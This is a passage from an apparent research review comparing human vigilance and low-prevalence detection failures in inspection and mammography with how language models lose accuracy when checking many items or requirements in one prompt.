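| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

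The hit rate falls by about six percentage points, but d′ barely changes. All the hit rates are overestimates, because Backmann and colleagues could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. This inflates d′ as well, though it doesn't obviously explain why d′ stays so steady.

The Norwegian and English results may not conflict, because the English data are compatible with either no decline or one as large as Norway's. In the English study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that estimate compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, and the lower end of the interval compounds to a fall of about 20%. The Norwegian rate of correctly flagged cancers fell by about 10% between the 10th and 200th positions.

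The Norwegian data also show that comparing short batches with long ones can be misleading. Radiologists correctly flagged cancer in 47.7 of every 1,000 readings when they read a single case, compared with 3.6 in batches of more than 120. This difference does not mean they were 13 times better at reading a mammogram when it was the only one. Backmann and colleagues think radiologists sometimes heard about suspicious cases from coworkers and read those first. The researchers therefore excluded the first three positions in each batch from their main estimates, but some of this bias may remain.

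### From the laboratory to the workplace

Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement results largely from how experimenters design vigilance tasks, particularly from forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that researchers have also found declines in realistic studies of automated driving, and in surveillance and military monitoring. Whether a laboratory result applies to a particular job depends on how many features the job shares with the laboratory task.

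| Feature | Typical laboratory task | Self-paced mammogram reading | Paced production line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets are rare | Yes | Yes | Often |
| The task sets the pace | Yes | No | Yes |
| Little depends on a miss | Yes | No | Varies |
| The checker is a novice | Usually | No | Usually not |

Rarity alone cannot cause a large decrement, since cancers are about as rare in screening as double jumps were on Mackworth's clock. It may still be necessary, since the chip inspectors at IBM showed no decline over half a day and faults were common among their chips.

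High stakes do not reliably prevent the decline either. The wartime radar observers missed more submarines as time went on, even though their own side depended on them. They were also extensively trained, so the decline is not limited to inexperienced people. Practice can help with some tasks, however. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, performance did not decline during the watch among people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic. It did decline among people whose task still required deliberate effort.

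This leaves pace as the most likely reason why mammogram readers differ from radar observers. A blip disappears even if nobody has noticed it, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader makes a decision. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay in view. A reader whose attention drifts for ten seconds just takes longer to finish, whereas someone watching Mackworth's clock misses ten movements. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners suggests that workload also matters. The screeners, who controlled the timing themselves, showed little decline at low and medium workloads but did decline at high workload.

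On a paced production line, the belt takes each part away after a fixed time, and faults are often rare. The inspectors may be experienced and motivated, but so were the wartime observers. The laboratory findings therefore apply much better to the production line than to the screening clinic. Purswell and Hoag's example of an inspector who catches far fewer faults after the first half-hour is at least plausible here. A regular belt may be less harmful than an irregular one, because an inspector who knows when the next part will arrive can rest briefly between parts. In laboratory tasks, people do worse when items arrive at unpredictable times.

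All the main theories of the decrement assume that something in the person changes with time on the task, whether mental resources, interest or control over attention. Mackworth's remedies fit this assumption. Noyes lists them as shorter working periods, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments with similar results in other animals, in which stimulants reversed the decrement in rats and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders.

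A language model has no comparable state that runs down and recovers with rest, because its parameters (weights) do not change during a session.

A stricter threshold can also come from changing expectations rather than fatigue. People may begin a watch expecting too many targets and become more reluctant to report them as they learn how few there are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. This adjustment requires only some record of the earlier items, which a model has in its context when it checks a long batch in one session.

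## Rare faults and the low-prevalence effect

Long batches often contain a smaller share of faults than short ones. Faults also become rarer as the work under review improves, such as when a company's suppliers cut the share of wrong records from 10% to 1%. In many tasks, people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

The low-prevalence effect is distinct from fatigue, though the two can look alike. A break may restore an inspector's attention, but it doesn't make faults more common, and an inspector who expects few faults should miss more of them even in a short session. Embrey cites a 1961 finding by Colquhoun that detection depends on the share of items that are faulty, not on the number of faults per hour. For example, an inspector would see 60 faults an hour either at 10 items a minute with 10% faulty or at 100 items a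 minute with 1% faulty, but prevalence is ten times higher in the first case.

### Better products, more misses

In a 1968 experiment by Harris, which Embrey describes, four groups of inspectors did the same kind of scanning task at four defect rates. The rarer the defects, the smaller the share the inspectors caught. Baker and Schuck reanalysed the results in 1975, found no significant difference in sensitivity (d′) between the groups, and concluded that Harris was wrong to say accuracy had declined. Embrey thought both sides were right in their own terms. The inspectors did miss a larger share of defects when defects were rarer, but probably because they had adjusted their thresholds to the defect rate.

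Fox and Haslegrave studied factory inspectors who checked screws for faults. When the screws lay still, the share of faults the inspectors caught rose linearly with the share of screws that were faulty. The two shares were not significantly related when the screws moved past on a conveyor belt, perhaps because the belt's speed had a much larger effect.

Drury and Addison (1973), in *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density*, found the usual effect at a glassworks, where inspectors caught a smaller share of the faults as the incoming glass improved. The inspectors examined every item, and special examiners rechecked samples of what they had accepted and rejected. Drury and Addison concluded that the inspectors were trying to keep the share of faulty items in their output constant. According to Embrey, that share was one of the measures of their performance.

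A target of that kind allows a large rise in the miss rate when faults become rarer. If 10% of incoming items are faulty and the inspectors miss 10% of the faults, about 1.1% of the items they pass are faulty (ignoring false alarms). If only 2% of incoming items are faulty, the inspectors can miss 54% of the faults and still only about 1.1% of the items they pass will be faulty, so their customers would notice no difference.

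Signal detection theory gives another reason for a stricter threshold. It implies that a checker who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should flag an item only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the prevalence. Under the usual assumptions, the corresponding threshold c is ln(β)/d′. Take a checker with a d′ of 2.93 and suppose that both mistakes cost the same. At 50% prevalence the best c is 0, and the checker misses 7% of faults. At 1% prevalence the best c is about 1.57, and the checker misses 54%. A high miss rate can therefore be the right policy. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best c at 1% prevalence is 0 again, and a checker who becomes stricter is making a mistake.

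Inspectors need to know the fault rate to follow this formula. After twelve weeks at the glassworks, the examiners began to report their results to the inspectors much sooner. Misses fell by half and d′ rose. The inspectors' thresholds also began to vary with the fault rate, as the formula predicts. Embrey thought the inspectors might have gained a better idea of how common faults were, but they might also have gained a clearer idea of each mistake's consequences. In his own laboratory experiments, people adjusted properly to a new fault rate between sessions if they received feedback, and they adjusted to a change within a session if he warned them beforehand.

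### Rare targets in pictures

Research on the effect grew quickly after a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* likewise reports a fourfold increase in misses, along with a fall in false alarms.

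As in mammogram reading, each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer made a decision. This makes lapses of attention a less plausible explanation, but time on task could still contribute, because experimenters usually make the rare-target condition much longer to include enough targets. Wolfe's volunteers searched about 2,000 pictures when tools were rare and a few hundred when they were common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) used 270 displays at 10% prevalence and 54 at 50%, so that each condition had 27 targets.

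Other results suggest that rarity has an effect separate from fatigue. When Wolfe and Van Wert made targets very common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms, which fatigue would not explain. Peltier and Becker also gave 141 students a separate 15-minute vigilance test. The students' scores on it correlated only weakly with how well they found rare targets (0.29), while their performance with common targets correlated much more strongly (0.67).

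Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had radiologists read 100 mammograms as a set, half of them showing cancer, and also slipped the same 100 cases into the radiologists' ordinary work over many months, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the set and 30% of the same cancers in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic.

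The 18-percentage-point difference is three times the fall in the hit rate that Backmann and colleagues estimated between the 10th and 300th mammograms in a batch, so long clinical sessions are unlikely to explain most of it. But the clinic differed from the experiment in other ways too. For example, a false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, which gives a radiologist a reason to require stronger evidence before recalling a patient. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause about half of the errors in breast screening. That estimate seems plausible, but it relies heavily on this one comparison.

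Detection may depend on how rare a particular kind of fault is, as well as on how rare faults are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap could come from how easy they were to recognise.

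### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

A leading explanation, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010, is that rarity changes two decisions. People search until they find something or reach a quitting threshold, and they reach that threshold sooner when targets are rare. They also apply a stricter threshold when deciding whether something is a target.

These correspond roughly to the search and decision stages in Drury's model of inspection, so modest drops in both can together lower the hit rate substantially. Suppose an inspector finds 95% of faults and rejects 95% of those, for a hit rate of 90%. If rarity lowers both figures to 84%, the hit rate falls to 71%, even if the inspector could still recognise every fault as well as before.

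Peltier and Becker's results fit the idea of a quitting threshold. Students who searched longer before deciding that a display had no target were much better at finding rare targets (the correlation was 0.79). People seem to set this threshold partly by how long their successful searches have taken. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) controlled when people found targets by secretly introducing them near where people were looking. The average time to find a target affected when people gave up on displays without one, but the variability of that time did not.

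Researchers disagree about what causes the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff argued that people see the rare target but press the usual "absent" button out of habit, and found that the effect vanished when people could correct their last answer. Two other groups allowed corrections and still found the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement have more in common than the two-threshold model suggests.

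The effect is also hard to remove, although researchers have had some success with bursts of common targets, probe trials and rewards.

### What feedback does to the threshold

The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%), taken from 29 publications. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations.

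| Measure | Estimate (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shift to a stricter threshold at low prevalence | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 |
| Loss of d′ at low prevalence | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

The shift in threshold was very large and grew with the gap in prevalence. The change in d′ was not statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, or between tasks with and without time limits.

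The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts than large studies did, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely reason. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Feedback after every item made the shift about 0.97 larger, with a wide confidence interval of 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback at the end of each block had no clear effect, but that evidence all came from one publication.

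This need not contradict the glassworks result, where faster feedback halved the misses, because feedback can teach an inspector both how common faults are and what they look like. The rise in d′ at the glassworks suggests that the inspectors learned something about what the faults looked like.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 that when people sort items that vary along a continuous scale and one category becomes rarer, they start to put more borderline items into it. Caruso and colleagues report that this reversal has not appeared reliably in visual search. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the shift to a stricter threshold but did not clearly reverse it. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the low-prevalence effect in jobs where people rarely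 learn about their misses.

### Whether language models show the effect

A language model that judges one record in a fresh context cannot learn how rare faults are in the batch unless the prompt includes the fault rate. A high miss rate here cannot be a reaction to the other items. In a long batch, the model could in principle adjust its threshold for reporting a fault in response to the other items.

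In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini screen 6,642 candidate studies from five software-engineering reviews, both one at a time and in batches of 20. A systematic review collects all the research on a question, and screening means checking hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to include. Relevant studies correspond to faults here because they are what the checker is meant to pick out. The researchers also ran the single-study and batch versions with a sentence that gave the true share of relevant studies.

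Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's verdicts and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's, depending on the review. The table shows the net change in the share of studies each model included when it worked in batches without the extra sentence.

| Relevant studies in the review | Llama 3.3 70B (percentage points) | GPT-5 mini (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
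| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more studies in the four reviews where relevant ones were scarce and far fewer in the one where they were common, so the share it included moved towards the middle. People do the opposite, becoming more reluctant to flag rare targets and readier to flag very common ones. GPT-5 mini showed little change in the three reviews with the fewest relevant studies.

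In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, the published counts imply that batching led Llama to add 101 studies, 29 of them relevant, and to drop 13, all of them relevant. It therefore found a net 16 more of the 71 relevant studies but raised 72 more false alarms. This is the opposite of the human low-prevalence effect, in which misses rise and false alarms fall.

Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may implicitly compare the studies in a batch and include an intermediate share of them, though their experiment cannot identify the cause. This would be especially harmful when relevant studies are scarce. At 2.9% prevalence, about 55% of random batches of 20 contain no relevant study, so a model that tends to include at least one study from each batch would often include an irrelevant one.

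A simpler possibility is that batching made the verdicts noisier. Errors alone pull the apparent share of correct items towards the middle, as they do when fallible inspectors judge factory lots. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of an LLM judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Even with a fixed threshold, this judge overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%.

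Noise could explain some of the extra inclusions in the reviews with few relevant studies, but it does not explain the changes in the balanced review well. There, the figures imply that Llama switched 78 studies from include to exclude and only 2 from exclude to include. Random changes would be that lopsided only if Llama had originally included almost every study.

Telling the models the true share barely helped. When they screened studies one at a time, adding a sentence that stated the share changed at most 2.3% of Llama's verdicts in any review and 6.3% of GPT-5 mini's. In batches, it changed none of Llama's 6,642 verdicts, and it did not correct either model's shift in the balanced review. But Embrey's volunteers adjusted their thresholds when he warned them of a change.

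These results are weak evidence about prevalence itself. Only one review was balanced, so the reversal at the high end comes from 300 studies on a single topic. The reviews also differed in topic and inclusion criteria, either of which could have affected the verdicts. Hida and colleagues used only one arrangement of the batches and ran each condition once.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested LLM judges on records of clinical decisions into which the researchers had inserted errors, then calculated how often the judges' warnings would be correct if errors were rare. For the strongest judge, 63% of warnings would be correct if 5% of cases contained errors, but only 25% if 1% did. This calculation assumes that the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same as errors become rarer. If the judge became more reluctant to flag errors, as people do, a larger share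 of its warnings would be correct, but it would miss more errors.

Neither study varied the fault rate around a fixed set of items, so neither can show whether models have the low-prevalence effect seen in humans. A direct test could put the same ten faulty supplier records and the same set of sound records in two batches of 200, where one batch also contains 90 other faulty records and the other contains no more. If the model missed more of the ten in the batch with fewer faults and also raised fewer false alarms on the shared sound records, it would match the human pattern. The amount of reasoning it wrote about each record would help show whether it also stopped checking sooner.

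## The number of items in one prompt

Since 2023, researchers have given models the same items in prompts of different sizes, mostly to find out how much money combining requests could save. Most recent models judge up to about 100 easy items in one prompt nearly as well as they judge them one at a time. With several hundred, some models, but not all, become much less accurate. On harder items, accuracy can start to fall with ten or fewer in a prompt.

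### Batch prompting

*Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) proposed putting several questions in one prompt to save money. Each prompt began with 12 worked examples. If a question is about as long as an example, a prompt with one question uses 13 units of text, while a prompt with six uses 18, or three per question. In practice, six questions per prompt made OpenAI's Codex model up to five times cheaper to run.

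Cheng and colleagues reported comparable or better accuracy on ten datasets, but they used the batch size that had worked best for each one. At those sizes, the average loss was about one percentage point. With six questions per prompt, which gave the largest savings, the average loss was about six points. The losses varied widely between datasets. Accuracy stayed at 77.2% on a set of common-sense questions but fell from 86.6% to 68.1% on a set of addition and subtraction problems.

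An early test on a checking task found much larger losses. *BatchGEMBA* (Larionov and Eger, 2025) had models find the errors in translations and compared the resulting scores with human ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation fell from 0.61 with one translation per prompt to 0.34 with two, and was close to zero with 16.

Batch size was probably not the only cause. With two translations per prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50 when a second model shortened the text first. Three of the four setups that used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini also did better with four translations per prompt than with two, which would not happen if larger batches simply made results worse.

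### Exact totals over thousands of items

Chen and colleagues tested far larger batches, of 2 to 2,000 items, on eight easy tasks, such as counting the odd numbers, the positive film reviews, or the paragraphs that used "apple" to mean the company rather than the fruit. They first gave the items one at a time to nine models and kept only those that all nine judged correctly. Errors on a batch should therefore come from handling many items together rather than from the difficulty of any single item.

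Success rates fell slightly as prompts grew to about 100 items, and fell noticeably once they had more than 200. At 1,000 items, none of the sixteen models succeeded more than 40% of the time. Shuffling the items made little difference.

Compounding explains part of this collapse. A run succeeded only if its final total was exactly right, so one wrong verdict could make the whole run fail. Opposite mistakes can cancel out in a count, but the model also has to add up its verdicts correctly. Models often got the total wrong even when they had listed a verdict for every item.

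Those lists make it possible to estimate how much per-item accuracy fell. Each model that listed its verdicts received about 27,600 items in a full round of batches. The published averages imply that Grok 4 Fast got roughly 7% to 10% of them wrong, Llama 3.3 roughly 5% to 7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano less than 1%. The first two figures are ranges because the published table doesn't make clear how it counts failed runs.

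All four of these models had judged every item correctly when given one at a time. They would probably make a few errors if they repeated that test, so the lowest figures may have little to do with batching. The figures for Grok 4 Fast and Llama 3.3 are too high to explain this way, so per-item accuracy fell for at least these two models.

How often a model gets the total exactly right is a poor guide to its accuracy per item, because a run with one wrong item and a run with 500 wrong items both count as one failure. Averaged over all batch sizes, Grok 4 Fast got the total right 67% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash made far fewer mistakes on individual items.

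Grok 4 Fast's mistakes came in large clusters. One possible cause is that the model skipped a record in a numbered list and then attached every later verdict to the wrong record. A company could catch this error by asking the model to repeat each supplier's name next to its verdict.

The experiment's limit of 20,000 output tokens per run may also explain some of the collapse at the largest sizes. With 2,000 items, that leaves ten tokens for each, enough for a verdict but not for reasoning about it.

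### Screening abstracts and labelling tweets

Studies that score every verdict avoid the problem with exact totals. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 titles and abstracts, 93 of them relevant, for a medical review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. The batches ranged from one abstract to all 790, and the researchers repeated each batch size ten times.

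GPT-5 mini missed 1% of the relevant abstracts in batches of 100, 12% in batches of 200 and 52% in batches of 400. Its false-alarm rate also rose, from 4% in batches of 100 to 8% in batches of 400. By the standard formulas, its discriminability, d′, fell from about 4.1 to about 1.4 and its threshold, c, rose from about −0.3 to 0.7. The model became both stricter about including abstracts and much worse at telling relevant ones from irrelevant ones. By contrast, the d′ of the radiologists in Norway barely changed over 300 mammograms. The model's results would show the same pattern if it had lost its place in the list, because its verdicts would no longer match the abstracts.

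The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Each run with 400 abstracts per prompt needed only two prompts, so the figures are based on about 20 responses. Fagerberg and colleagues also kept the abstracts in the same order throughout, and the false-alarm rate varied a lot between runs.

The other models did not decline this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% of the relevant abstracts when it received all 790 at once. GPT-5 found 97% to 99% in batches of 10 to 200, but at 400 it failed to return a usable table even after several attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst when it received one abstract at a time, finding 85%, and improved to 98% in batches of 200.

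Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, ran a similar test on 3,962 tweets about content moderation. Eight models labelled the tweets for attributes such as topic and relevance, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six models stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size, while the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points in batches of 1,000.

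The two exceptions were GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. Many of their responses were unreadable, so the loss includes missing labels as well as wrong ones. GPT-5 mini's performance dropped sharply somewhere between 100 and 400 items in two unrelated studies, but not with smaller batches of abstracts.

A loss of two points is small compared with human disagreement. Pipal and colleagues note that the two people who originally labelled the tweets disagreed on 6% to 21% of them, depending on the question. But two points is the average across questions, and most models lost 5 to 9 points on relevance by 1,000 tweets. Xie and Alanwar found that average accuracy can also stay level while many individual verdicts change.

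Small models lose accuracy in much smaller batches. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on batches of up to 64 items. Accuracy was roughly stable below 16 items when the models sorted news by topic and below 8 when they solved school maths problems. It dropped sharply in larger batches, most of all for the smallest model, which began to produce repetitive or malformed text.

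### Harder items

Most of these items need little thought, so the results probably make large batches look safer than they are for harder checks. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* includes GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when ten of these questions shared a prompt, although it had solved each one in three separate attempts. The researchers estimated its single-question accuracy from fresh attempts, so the drop is not just due to lucky answers during selection.

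The researchers also measured how much reasoning the open models wrote about each task. For a prompt with k tasks, the amount per task was roughly k^m times the amount for a task on its own. The typical value of m was −0.54, although it varied widely between models and datasets. At that value, each of ten tasks in one prompt gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, so the total is about three times the amount for one task.

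This cut lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. All tasks lose about the same proportion of their reasoning, but easy tasks seem to have more than they need, so most of the errors occur on tasks that need long reasoning. Cutting off a model's reasoning early on a single task produced a similar pattern, with generally larger drops in accuracy. This supports the idea that lost reasoning causes at least some of the errors.

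Hurried inspectors at IBM showed a similar pattern. The size of the cut in output per question may also explain why Claude Opus 5 does comparatively well. When six GPQA questions shared a prompt, its output per question fell by 18%, compared with 67% for Qwen3 14B. On the full set of questions, including those it could not reliably solve, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, while Qwen3 14B's fell by 9.7.

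Which tasks lose accuracy in a batch depends on the model. Within one model, mostly the same tasks lost accuracy at different batch sizes (a correlation of 0.81), but between models the correlation was only 0.24. If a company knows which supplier records a model gets wrong in a batch, it can therefore expect that model to make errors on similar records again, but the company should repeat the test if it changes models.

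### When batching helps

Seeing other items can also improve a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have done better on batches of abstracts partly because the 93 relevant ones came from only 53 trials. The models had instructions to include any paper from a trial they had already included, which they could follow only when both papers were in the same prompt. Pipal and colleagues found that several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches. They suggest that the other tweets helped the models tell where one topic ends and another begins.

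*Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect deliberately. One model answers questions, and a second checks the answers and sends doubtful ones back for revision. With GPT-4o, having the checker review four or eight answers together instead of one at a time raised final accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points across six datasets. The largest gain was in detecting fraudulent online sellers, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 74.0%. Accuracy on maths questions fell from 86.5% to 85.3%.

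The difference makes sense because a suspicious seller is easier to spot beside ordinary ones, whereas seeing other calculations does not help with checking one. Performance tended to peak at moderate batch sizes. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues report some results for batches of four and others for batches of eight.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, found gains in an even larger share of their tests. They had models predict how people would answer survey questions, given some of each person's other answers. Grouping related questions raised accuracy in 46 of 48 combinations of model, survey and amount of background information. However, each batch included the background answers selected for every question in it, so the model had more information for each prediction than if it had been asked that question alone. This probably explains some of the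 gain. Checking supplier records against a register offers no such benefit unless the records are related.

### Unusable output

Batching can also fail in a way that accuracy scores only partly reflect. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) tested five models with ten items per prompt on 34 text-classification tasks from political science. The models' average F1 scores hardly changed, moving by between −0.025 and +0.010, even with unusable answers counted as failures. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct.

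A few results were far worse than those averages. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items on one task, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 51% on another. In a separate test, the much stronger GPT-5.5 gave unusable answers for 68% of the items on the same task as Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the models received one item at a time, fewer than one answer in a thousand was unusable.

A program can detect most failures of this kind and try again, so they are less dangerous than wrong verdicts that look normal. Missing verdicts are also easy to detect, but only if somebody counts the verdicts returned. In the item-by-item runs by Chen and colleagues, models left out some items in 171 of 4,620 runs, nearly always when the batch had 500 or more. The model suggested splitting the batch in only 27 of those runs.

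The table compares the main results.

| Study | Models | Task | Items per prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Codex | Ten question and language datasets | 1–6 | Average loss of about 6 points at six |
| Larionov and Eger | Five, including GPT-4o | Finding errors in translations | 1–16 | GPT-4o's agreement with people nearly vanishes at 16 |
| Chen and colleagues | Sixteen, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight easy counting and adding tasks | 2–2,000 | Slight loss to about 100; no model above 40% exact totals at 1,000 |
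| Fagerberg and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Screening medical abstracts | 1–790 | GPT-5 mini's hit rate 0.48 at 400; Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.98 at 790 |
| Pipal and colleagues | Eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Labelling tweets | 1–1,000 | Six models within 2 points up to 100; two collapse from 250 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 14B and 32B | News topics; school maths | 1–64 | Stable below 16 (news) or 8 (maths), then a sharp drop |
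| *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* | Eight, including Claude Opus 5 | Eight datasets, from simple facts to hard science | 1–20 | Claude Opus 5 loses about 7 points on hard questions at ten; little or no loss on the simplest |
| Hilbig | Five open models; GPT-5.5 separately | Classifying political texts | 1 and 10 | Little average change; up to 72% unusable answers on single tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next 80B | Reviewing another model's answers | 1–16 | Usually better at 4 or 8; slightly worse on maths |
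| Li and colleagues | Four, including DeepSeek V4 Pro | Predicting survey answers | Various | Better in 46 of 48 combinations |

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Opus 5 is the closest to them, and its results suggest that better models lose less accuracy but still lose some. The limits of 100 or 200 items are therefore probably out of date for the best models, while the difference between easy and hard items may last longer.

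### Count or length

A prompt with more items is also longer, so either the number of items or the length could cause the losses. Chen and colleagues argue that the number of items matters more. Across their runs, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the total length of the text. When they compared batches with the same number of items, length had almost no correlation with success.

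The gap between −0.61 and −0.37 is weaker evidence than it looks, because length also varied by task. News articles averaged 371 words and arithmetic questions fewer than five, but models did worst on arithmetic. Mixing short, difficult items with long, easy ones would make length seem less harmful, even if longer text always made a given task harder.

The padding experiment is better evidence because it changed the length of the same items. Chen and colleagues added filler that lengthened the average item from 136 tokens to 326, with little effect on success. Whether the filler came at the start, middle or end of an item made no difference.

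But this filler was easy to ignore because it repeated the same few sentences about green grass and blue sky seven times, between labels that marked it as irrelevant. The unimportant parts of a supplier record are not labeled, so a model has to read them to determine that they are unimportant.

Pipal and colleagues used more realistic filler. They first asked for up to 25 labels per tweet, which made the instructions about 3,400 tokens longer than asking for four. Accuracy was 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points lower for seven of the eight models than when they asked for one label at a time. They then went back to four labels and filled the extra space with background on the history and regulation of content moderation. All eight models did as well as they had without the filler. The extra labels therefore caused the loss rather than the added length, although 3,400 tokens is not much text for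 a modern model.

Longer text can reduce accuracy by itself, however. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 97% of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them was 24% lower than with short prompts.

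Distraction cannot be the only cause of this drop. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. In the blocked test, the only difference from a short prompt was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, lost 8 to 50 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task.

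Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy when the filler was blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and none on adding up numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same maths problems. A Claude model lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions, but the published results for Claude contain identical rows for two different tasks, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

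These findings are compatible with the padding experiment. Du and colleagues found that much of the harm to the small models came within the first 7,000 tokens. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a batch of 100 items was about 13,600 tokens long before they added any filler, so most of the harm from length may have already occurred. The models Chen and colleagues tested were also mostly newer and larger.

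Early work by Cheng and colleagues gives better evidence than either kind of experiment about text that a model has to use. They had Codex answer questions about tables, keeping the number of questions the same but varying how much of each table they included. With about 24 tokens per table, putting six questions in one prompt instead of one lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 41.3%. With about 216 tokens per table, it lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 38.0%. The extra text raised accuracy when the model had one table to read but lowered it when the model had six. Codex is now a very old model, but a batch of supplier records is more like those tables than like blank space.

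## Many requirements checked against one long piece of work

The 200 supplier records are a batch of objects that a checker compares with one standard. A checker can also have a batch of requirements to compare with a single object. For example, the company might give a second model the full trajectory of the agent that checked the records, and ask whether the agent looked up every supplier in the official register and whether it left the company's own files unchanged. The evidence on each question could be anywhere in the trajectory.

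LLM judges usually grade reports and agents' work against a list of requirements, called a rubric. A judge can check one requirement per call, which means processing the whole text again each time, or several at once. Capable judges do about equally well either way on short texts, but on long trajectories, putting even four or five requirements in one call appears to seriously reduce their accuracy.

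A fault here is an unmet requirement, so a miss is an unmet requirement that the judge accepts as met.

### One requirement per call

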